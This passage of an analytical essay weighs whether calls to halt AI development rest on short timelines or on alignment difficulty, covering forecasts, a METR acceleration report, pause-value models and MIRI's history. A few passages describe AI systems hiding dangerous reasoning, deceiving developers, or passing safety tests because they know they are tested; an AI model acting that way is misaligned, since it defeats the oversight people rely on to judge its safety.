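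Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two groups. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI must be more capable than the panel's AGI, yet the project's forecasters give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel's definition adds a price limit, commercial release and majority agreement, which might account for a few years but hardly twenty. Most of the rest must come from disagreement about how fast AI is moving, though the panel also answered six months earlier.

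Of these forecasters, the AI Futures group has revised its dates most visibly. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median for that "intelligence explosion" had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and some of his co-authors expected it in the early 2030s. By the following winter his median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story, gives the group's new date for superintelligence as 2034. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, an International AI Safety Report author, as saying that many other people had pushed their dates back that year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. In February 2026 the group judged that progress was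 at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Much of this change came from data from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. The forecasters had thought that this length was doubling every five and a half months, and they revised that to every four to four and a half months. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

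One of the methods behind the August forecasts is simple enough to work through. Call the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers the uplift, and assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that the uplift is 2 today, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time left is then

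5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's uplift is only 1.04, and with that figure the answer is about 44 months, or spring 2030. If the doubling time is three and a half months and today's uplift really is 2, it is November 2027. Reasonable people could pick any of these inputs.

Forecasters then adjust the dates further by judgement. A member of the AI Futures Project, whose own date is later than Kokotajlo's, guesses that their biggest difference outside the model's parameters is "vibes" about where coding agents are heading. Even a single forecaster's range can span decades. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

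The newest forecasts followed a METR report of 5 November. After an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. The AI Futures forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4%. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

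That is serious evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon, but it has some weaknesses. METR published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusions. It looked at only one company. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, which Zvi complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

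Metaculus forecasts haven't changed in the same way. The date for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game, has moved later. In July 2026, the date for a fully general system was October 2032, almost the same as in 2023. That system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, a skill an AI wouldn't need in order to overpower humanity. Metaculus also asks when the event will happen, so its forecasters have to allow for wars, recessions and halts to development. If governments looked more likely to impose a halt, the date would move later, and it would be circular to cite the later date as a reason not to impose one. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have avoided this problem by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

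A good track record would be a reason to prefer one group's forecasts to another's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, but AI researchers had underestimated it too. Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%. This is a good reason to suspect that a forecast of 2050 is too late. But most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and AGI as the panel defines it must be able to do people's jobs as well as answer exam questions.

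Some forecasts are too vague to be scored. The 2026 *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction has no definition, so it will be hard to mark right or wrong next year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its estimates earlier, but that none was reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out. The November evidence makes AGI soon more plausible than it was when that review appeared. It also supports the claim that the date is unknown, because specialists who update their forecasts every few months had just missed something large.

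### Whether the demands moved with the dates

If calls for a halt depended on superintelligence arriving soon, they should have softened in the winter of 2025–26 and hardened by the autumn, and some did harden. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. That urgency explicitly depends on the date, but they had already published their plan for an international agreement by August, when they thought their timelines had barely changed. The METR report made them want a pause sooner.

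Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a less clear case. In September he called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and by early December he had published a second essay on what legislation should include, as Zvi reports in *AI #197*. Progress at his company was accelerating during this period, but The Indian Express describes his first call as a response to that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents. He may have asked for a slowdown because of those incidents, without having changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive.

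No prominent advocate appears to have withdrawn a call for a halt when forecasts lengthened. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, had already explained why she wouldn't. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk was "too high and too close", and that most new forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong enough policy. Her policy is an indefinite pause on frontier models until it is safe to continue. "Too close" is also a claim about timing, but it is loose enough that a delay of two years doesn't contradict it.

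Unchanged demands are what we would expect from people who accept the unknown-date and late-solution claims, but also from people who are merely stubborn. The winter of 2025–26 wasn't much of a test, since Kokotajlo's date moved by only a year or two. A proper test would need forecasts to lengthen by decades, which hasn't happened in recent years. One commenter, who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger but expects superintelligence to take a long time, has wished that someone more prominent would say both things in public. If today's language models turn out not to lead to superintelligence, people may decide that the whole movement raised a false alarm, and it would help to have an advocate who never predicted superintelligence by 2027.

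### Does a moratorium need short timelines?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued that a moratorium makes sense only if timelines are short. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be asking for a moratorium if they thought the chance of AGI in the next few decades was extremely low. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish that a moratorium makes sense only if timelines are short. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within 25 doesn't have especially short timelines, but doesn't think the chance in the next few decades is extremely low either. A defender of the book replied that a range of 5 to 50 years is now a common view and a fair place to start.

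That range still leaves the critic with a point. If dangerous AI is five years away, a halt has to begin very soon. If it is fifty years away, a halt that begins this year imposes decades of costs before it prevents anything, and governments might do better to wait. How long they can wait depends on how long a halt takes to build. Let w be the number of years before governments start work on one, and L the number of years the work takes. They will be too late if

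A < w + L.

Treaties can make L large because they often take years to negotiate and bring into force. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, as in 1963, when three of them settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, though only after years of failed talks. If a treaty on AI takes nine years, even an expert who expects AGI in 2050 has good reason to want negotiations to start now, because waiting until the 2040s would leave very little margin.

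Negotiating a treaty is preparation, though, and companies can keep training models while diplomats argue about inspections. The slowness of treaties is a reason to halt now only if dangerous AI has a real chance of arriving during those nine years. Someone who thinks it does may want an immediate, rough halt among a few governments or companies until the treaty is ready.

The claim that warning may never come supports an immediate halt more strongly, because it removes the option of waiting for a signal. The METR report did provide a warning, so "never" looks too strong. But by the AI Futures dates, that warning came at most about a year before a superhuman AI researcher, which is of little use if L is nine years. The evidence also came from unreleased models at a company that had invited the investigators in, and the public got a redacted version. A government that waits for an unmistakable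 public signal may not get one in time. Even so, the argument needs a substantial chance that superintelligence will arrive early, because otherwise it would have supported a halt equally well in 1965.

The case for waiting for a signal is also political. The researcher Carl Shulman has warned that campaigning for a pause too early might spoil the chance of agreement when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Supporters of an early campaign answer that people need time to get used to the idea, and that a frightening incident will help only if they have already heard of a pause. Both could be right, since people can start campaigning years before they want the pause to begin.

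Better chips and algorithms give governments another reason not to wait. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system halves every year. A system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years and fewer than 100 in ten. Inspectors can find a building full of 100,000 chips by its electricity supply alone, but they would struggle to find 100 in a basement. Waiting therefore makes a halt harder to enforce, whether dangerous AI is five years away or thirty.

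A halt that banned only large training runs would have the same problem unless, as Yudkowsky warned, progress in hardware and software stopped too. Governments could start registering and tracking chips next year without stopping anyone's work, and that would make a later halt much easier to enforce. Stopping research on algorithms would be far more intrusive, and the people subject to the ban would want to know how likely superintelligence is to arrive early.

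The critic on the forum also doubted that anyone can prepare for AGI before knowing what science will produce it. If the decisive breakthrough needs few chips, a register of large data centres will miss it, and a halt that relies on the same register won't prevent it. That possibility is a reason to prepare in more than one way, but it doesn't help decide between preparation and a halt.

Elmore describes her proposal as robust to timeline length. A policy is robust in this sense if it is the right one for every arrival date a person considers plausible. A halt now meets this test for someone who expects superintelligence between 2027 and 2035 and accepts the other premises. For someone guided by the Forecasting Research Institute's middle range of 2039 to 2065, tracking chips and opening negotiations easily meet it, but a halt this year does not, unless they think the chance of an earlier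 arrival is large enough to justify one.

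## How the two premises combine: what a delay buys

Whether an early arrival is likely enough to justify a halt depends partly on what researchers could do with the extra years. A small model can illustrate this numerically, but its inputs are invented, so its results are not a forecast.

### Two dates and a halt

Suppose dangerous AI is A years away and a halt adds D years, giving researchers A + D years in total. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the model uses a range of possible times with a median of m years, meaning the work has an even chance of taking less than m years.

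The range follows a lognormal distribution, so the work is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. This suits research, which can overrun by decades but can't take less than zero years. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true time is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. For a median of five years, that means between about two and fourteen years.

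The chance that researchers finish before dangerous AI arrives is then

Φ(ln((A + D)/m)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ (the Greek letter phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. Φ(0) is 50%, because half the curve lies to the left of its middle. One standard deviation above the middle it is 84%, and one below it is 16%. If researchers have exactly m years, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the chance is 50%, as it should be.

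In most of the table, AI is three years away. That is later than the AI Futures forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, but much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI.

| Median time to solve alignment | AI in 3 years, no halt | AI in 3 years, 2-year pause | AI in 3 years, 20-year halt | AI in 20 years, no halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 95% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
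| 5 years | 30% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 30 years | 1% | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| 100 years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 7% | 5% |

A short pause helps most when alignment is moderately hard. If the median estimate of the time needed to solve alignment is five years, a two-year pause raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. With a median of one year it adds only 8 points, because researchers would probably have finished anyway, and with a median of thirty years it adds less than 3. The gain is largest when m = √(A(A + D)), where m is the median, A is the time available without a pause, and D is the length of the pause. For the two-year pause, that median is a little under four years. Proposals for a delay of a year or two therefore make the most sense to people who think alignment is about that hard.

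If alignment is much harder, only a very long halt is any use. Even twenty extra years leave researchers more likely to fail than to succeed when the median is thirty. The formula can be turned around to show how long a halt has to last for a 90% chance of success:

D = 3.6m − A.

If AI is three years away, the halt has to last about seven months if the median is one year, 15 years if it is five, and 105 years if it is thirty. If AI is twenty years away, no halt is needed with a median of five years, but the halt still has to last 88 years with a median of thirty.

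So timing mostly determines when a halt must begin, and difficulty mostly determines how long it must last. In the model, a halt gives researchers A + D years no matter when it starts, as long as it starts before dangerous AI arrives. In practice, nobody can wait until just before then, because a halt takes time to set up. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* suggests that a pause now would also make a later one much more likely.

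Ruth, the imaginary advocate, expects AI in two years and thinks alignment will take twenty. If twenty years is her median, the halt of eighteen years she might naturally ask for gives only an even chance of success, and meeting the 90% rule takes seventy.

An exit condition is one way to avoid this problem, because it ends the halt when the research is finished. If AI is three years away and the median time to solve alignment is five years, there is a 30% chance that researchers finish without a halt, a 63% chance that they need one of up to twenty years, and a 6% chance that they need a longer one. Governments wouldn't have to know in advance how long the halt must last, but they would have to recognise a solution, and the model assumes that they can.

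### Where the model is too simple

A width of 1 assumes a fair amount of confidence about how long alignment will take, and many people have much less. Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready*, writes that even decades "might or might not be enough time to prepare", given how young alignment science is. With AI three years away and a median of thirty years, raising the width to 2 increases the chance of success from 1% to 12%. With a median of a hundred years, the chance rises from 0.02% to 4%. Someone who is almost certain that alignment won't be solved in time must therefore believe both that it will take very long and that they know roughly how long. Wider uncertainty also makes a short pause more useful against a hard problem. At a median of thirty years, the two-year pause adds 6 percentage points instead of 3.

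The arrival date is uncertain too, and putting an average date into the formula can be misleading. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in twenty, and the median time to solve alignment is five years. The chance of success is 61%, the average of the chances in the two cases, but the formula gives 80% for the average arrival date of 11.5 years. A two-year pause adds 20 percentage points if AI would have arrived in three years, but only about one point if it would have arrived in twenty. Almost all the benefit comes from the possibility that AI arrives early, even if an early arrival is no more likely than a late one.

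The two dates may also be correlated. If both are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, and the medians are three years for AI and five for alignment, researchers finish first 36% of the time when the dates are independent, but only 21% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. In many of the independent cases where researchers finish first, AI runs late while alignment stays on schedule, and correlation makes that combination less likely. The dates could be correlated if researchers need nearly dangerous systems to test their ideas, or if AI systems do much of the alignment research themselves. In either case, slowing AI would also slow alignment.

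A halt might therefore buy fewer than D years of research. If each year of it is worth a fraction f of an ordinary year, the chance of success becomes

Φ(ln((A + fD)/m)).

With f at one half, a twenty-year halt gives a 20% chance instead of 40% at a median of thirty years. Some opponents of a pause expect f to be low. They point out that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that much of the theory they worked on instead has aged badly. But a halt that began now would leave researchers with far better systems than they had in 2020, and they could spend years working out how those systems function. If governments moved some frontier-model engineers to alignment, f could even be greater than 1.

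Progress that continues during the halt can also cancel part of the delay. Suppose AI is three years away when a two-year pause begins, but chips keep getting cheaper, so developers need only two more years after the pause. The pause then delays AI by one year instead of two. People call this an overhang, and it matters much less for a long halt. If a twenty-year halt reduced the remaining three years to one, researchers would still have 21 years, compared with 23 without the overhang.

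Perhaps the biggest simplification is treating alignment as either solved or not. In practice, developers would probably have to choose between launching a system with, say, a 10% chance of disaster and working longer to reduce it to 5%. The length of the halt then depends on how fast the risk falls and how much risk people will accept in exchange for the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modeled this choice, but an older model of research is useful to consider first because it covers the case where nobody has much idea how hard the problem is.

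### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how to plan work on problems whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) assumes that the chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Elsewhere, Cotton-Barratt writes the relation as a formula, with expected benefit proportional to log(R) plus a constant, where R is the amount of resources. If a problem might need ten, a hundred or a thousand researcher-years, and none of these seems much likelier than the others, then each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work is therefore worth less when many years of work are already coming.

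The same reasoning applies to time if the amount of research done each year stays constant. Suppose alignment could take anything from one year to a thousand, with the probability spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. The chance of finishing within T years is then log₁₀(T)/3. If AI is three years away, the chance is 16%. A two-year pause raises it to 23%, and a twenty-year halt raises it to 45%. If AI is twenty years away, the two-year pause adds little more than one percentage point. Doubling the available time adds 10 points, whether from three years to six or from thirty to sixty.

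This picture is more hopeful than the bottom rows of the table and less hopeful than the top ones. It also means that someone with no idea how hard alignment is has more reason to want extra time when less time remains.

If the field keeps growing, the answer changes. When the total finished work doubles every three years, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so a two-year pause adds about 7 points whether AI is three years away or twenty. But this again assumes that more people can always speed up the work. If some of it needs 25 years of serial research time, as in Soares's model, the chance of finishing within ten years is zero, however large the field becomes.

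Cotton-Barratt built his model to answer a slightly different question, which was whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that comes soon or AI that comes later. He defined soon as within twenty years of 2015 and later as the five decades after that. He then compared the value of a little extra work on each by multiplying three ratios:

Comparing the case where advanced AI arrives soon with the case where it arrives later involves multiplying three ratios. The first is the chance that it arrives soon divided by the chance that it arrives later. The second is the relevance of today's work if it arrives soon divided by that work's relevance if it arrives later. The third is the total work done if it arrives later divided by the total done if it arrives soon.

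A few of his colleagues gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the ratios, which multiply to about 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, but extra work on the early case was still about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, because so few people would have time to contribute to it. In a second model, work done now attracts more work in the future, and this effect has longer to build if AI comes later. In that model, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

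The individual estimates varied widely, and Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the conclusion. The first ratio is probably the most out of date. The Metaculus forecast for a general AI system is now 2032, which falls within his "soon" period. If the ratio is 1 and the other medians stay as they were, work on the early case is favoured by 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second. That supports urgent research and, for the same reason, a delay if AI comes early. It doesn't establish that the delay is worth its downsides, which Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out.

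### How long people alive today should wait

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding when to have a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

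He counts only the interests of people who are alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence adds only twenty years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

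The more interesting version lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let h₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and h₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(h₀ + r)/(h₀ − h₁)),

or immediately if that comes out below zero. At t*, the benefit of reducing the risk a little further exactly balances the loss from the people who would die while waiting. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

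| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

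Alignment can be hard here because the initial risk is high or because progress is slow. A higher initial risk means waiting longer, or at least no less. Slower progress can mean waiting longer or not waiting at all. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by half each year, people should wait about four years, and if it falls by 10% a year, they should wait more than nine. If it falls by only 1% a year, they shouldn't wait at all, because most of them would be dead before the system became much safer.

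Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (h₀ − h₁)/(h₀ + r). That is about 19% with progress of 10% a year, and about 69% with progress of 1% a year. Few people who want a halt would agree to lift it while the chance of everyone dying was still 69%.

Some of Bostrom's other assumptions make a large difference when progress is slow. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, living for centuries counts for much less. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice then changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. With an initial risk of 99%, the best delay grows from 35.5 years to 97. It shortens again if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, and his tables support this for fast or moderate progress. For slow progress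 and a high initial risk, which is roughly what MIRI expects, the best delay can be anywhere from none to most of a century, depending on how people value the future.

Assuming a constant death rate also seems to overstate the harm of waiting. A rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is roughly 0.75% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year). With 0.75% for h₀, an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about twenty years instead of nine. Twenty is probably too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, deaths during a pause of a few years would be much rarer than Bostrom's formula implies.

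Counting future generations changes the answer more than any of this. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from that point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The model recommends waiting until another year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year's background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, while the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. People with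 the same beliefs about how hard alignment is could therefore favour a halt of ten years or one of forty.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom's more detailed models also differ from the simple two-date model on when to pause. He thinks safety research will go much faster once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for another year. After that, the rate drops to 5% or 10% a year and eventually to 2%.

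Those first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half. If the risk falls by 5% a year, as Bostrom assumes it does before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take nearly thirteen years. If he is right, a year of delay just after AGI reduces the risk about as much as ten years of delay now. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years. If the initial risk in that scenario is 80% or more, hurrying is no longer best, and the pause grows to between two and six years.

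The rates are assumed, not measured. A larger problem is that somebody has to run a working AGI to study it. If it can overpower humanity, running it is already the first critical try, and a pause before wide deployment comes too late to prevent that. Bostrom's plan works best if, for some period, a system is advanced enough for researchers to learn what they need from it but too weak to escape them. People who expect AI to improve gradually can reasonably hope for such a period, but Yudkowsky expects some of the most important problems to appear only after the system can deceive its developers.

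The same disagreement affects Bostrom's model of safety testing. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and developers use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, with slightly more risk. This is a good argument for using evidence to decide when a pause ends, instead of fixing its length in advance. But a dangerous system that knew it was being tested might pass every time, and the tests would then shorten the pause before its launch.

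Shulman's worry that an early campaign might spoil a later pause has already had a small test. *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a pause even if the chance of ruin is only 5%. A commenter on the post imagined a campaign that failed to stop GPT-5, and wrote that if that model and the next two came out and nothing terrible happened, the idea of a pause could become a laughing stock by the time it was needed. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and calls for a slowdown have grown louder, partly because of this year's hacking incidents. So the prediction looks wrong so far, at least about campaigning. A pause that governments imposed at great expense might do more damage to the idea if it seemed to achieve nothing.

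### If the halt doesn't end

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects, a recession and enforcement that drifts towards totalitarianism. He also worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might postpone it again, particularly if they were healthy and comfortable enough to wait. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks there is a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban. He compares it to the bans on human cloning and on editing human embryos' inherited genes, which governments may never lift.

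This danger grows with the length of the halt. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months. If AI is three years away and the median estimate of the time needed to solve alignment is five years, a six-month pause would raise the chance of success from 30% to 36%. With a median of thirty years, it would add less than one percentage point. Anyone who thinks alignment is that hard needs an international prohibition, which can last much longer. Bostrom considers this kind of halt the most likely to become permanent, because a tightly enforced prohibition leaves nowhere for development to continue.

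A halt could also outlast its legal end if, as wolajacy fears, it brings on an AI winter. The fear is reasonable, because investors who lose heavily on data centres may not come back. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, but returned within about a decade both times. Reactor building in the United States, by contrast, slumped in the late 1970s and has never come close to recovering. A winter after a halt seems more likely to end as the earlier AI winters did, since the chips, the published methods and many of the researchers would still be there, and any country that resumed would have a strong incentive to move quickly.

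The fear of a winter is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang. AI will advance unusually fast after a pause if cheap chips and better algorithms pile up in the meantime, but it will hardly advance at all if investors have left for good. A short pause might cause an overhang and a long one might cause a winter, but an opponent of a pause can't count the full harm of both against the same pause.

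Not everyone would see a winter as a failure. Someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years of research might welcome twenty years without new frontier models, even if governments had asked for only two. But people who are old or ill now would usually never benefit from superintelligence if an accident delayed it by twenty years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, a mathematician who expects his own survival to depend on how the race to superintelligence goes, finds Bostrom's case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

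However, even an advocate of a long halt should worry that a winter would slow alignment research. Much of the funding for this research comes from AI companies or from people who made their fortunes in technology, and it could disappear along with other AI funding. If alignment research ran at a tenth of its present pace, a twenty-year winter would add two years' worth of work, the same as a two-year pause with research at full speed. Governments could prevent this by paying for the research themselves, preferably with money committed before the halt begins.

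## Advocates who rely mainly on difficulty

MIRI is the closest real counterpart to Daniel, the imaginary advocate who would still want a halt if advanced AI were fifty years away. Its leaders expect such AI soon, but they think alignment will take so long that researchers would not have enough time even if the AI arrived decades later than forecast. MIRI's writings seldom separate the two premises, so a reader has to apply the counterfactual test to each claim individually.

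### Which claims are about difficulty

In *The Problem*, MIRI says that alignment could take "multiple generations of researchers", which is a claim only about difficulty. MIRI then adds that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. This second claim depends on both difficulty and timing, because "that much time" means several generations. If alignment needed only a month, MIRI would presumably agree that there was enough time.

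MIRI makes its pure timing claims near the beginning. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It would be moderately surprised if such AI took two decades to arrive, and even that is too little time for one generation of researchers to finish the work on alignment.

Much of the statement argues for the difficulty premise, on grounds that do not depend on timing. Developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a system or for checking that it is there. If they reject systems that show dangerous patterns of thought, they may end up with systems that hide those patterns better. Researchers might one day have a theory that predicts, from a system's behaviour in training, what it would do with a real chance to take over, but they could test the theory fully only by giving a system that chance.

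MIRI also doubts that money would help much. It thinks a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment couldn't tell the solutions that work from the ones that kill everyone. Whoever organised the programme would have to pick out the few competent experts from many people with strong incentives to lie, to themselves as well as to regulators, about how promising their proposals are. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every bad proposal, even if that meant rejecting all of them at first. MIRI believes too few such experts exist now.

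On MIRI's account of a crash programme, the staff could announce success after five years and find out they were wrong only when they switched the system on. In Soares's toy model, the obstacle is instead that some pieces of work take 25 years however many people join in, though everybody knows when a piece is finished.

| MIRI's claim | Premise | If people knew that AI was fifty years away |
|---|---|---|
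| Alignment could take multiple generations | Difficulty | Unchanged |
| A crash programme couldn't recognise a correct solution | Difficulty | True today, but the field would have time to train better judges |
| Nobody can fully test a theory of alignment in advance | Difficulty | Unchanged |
| The world is extremely unlikely to have enough time | Both | Doubtful |
| AI could surpass every human within a year or two | Timing | False |
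| A "wait and see" approach is probably not survivable | Mostly timing | False for the next few decades |

MIRI's case draws substantially on both premises, but its 2024 strategy update is more explicit about which matters more. MIRI writes there that the "primary reason" for thinking the situation dire is that people know vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they probably need to. In the discussion below the update, someone answering on MIRI's behalf wrote that they were comfortable relying on the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

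The same person then described a world in which alignment was only half as difficult, where people could safely use AI for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology but couldn't get it to pursue humanity's deepest values. In that case, this person would want to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI, and wouldn't accept a much lower chance of success in exchange for an agreement between governments to monitor large computing clusters. So if alignment were easier but AI arrived at the same time, this person would favor a very different plan instead of a halt.

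### How the position formed

For most of its history MIRI didn't ask for a halt. From 2013 to 2018 it worked mainly on mathematical problems that seemed relevant to alignment. In 2017, by MIRI's own account, trends in AI funding and progress made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon. They responded to this concern about timing by trying a new set of engineering-heavy research directions alongside the existing programme.

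The difficulty premise grew stronger later. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. By late 2021 Yudkowsky couldn't see "a way out through hard work alone". Even then MIRI didn't turn to governments, because the obstacles to a worldwide agreement seemed so obvious. It had more hope of finding a technical way to stop dangerous AI from spreading, although little of the necessary research existed.

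MIRI changed its mind in 2023, and its strategy update gives two reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive than it expected. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the forum that Bourgon attended by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long.

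This history suggests that difficulty matters more to MIRI than timing, because MIRI didn't call for a halt in 2017, when it came to expect advanced AI sooner. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, so those staff shortened their timelines again around the time MIRI began calling for a halt. MIRI might also have wanted a halt in 2017 but not asked for one because it seemed politically hopeless.

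By the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers had given numerical estimates for the timing premise in an internal poll. Their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. The mean was higher partly because one researcher said 52 years, while most of the others said less than ten.

### If superintelligence were fifty years away

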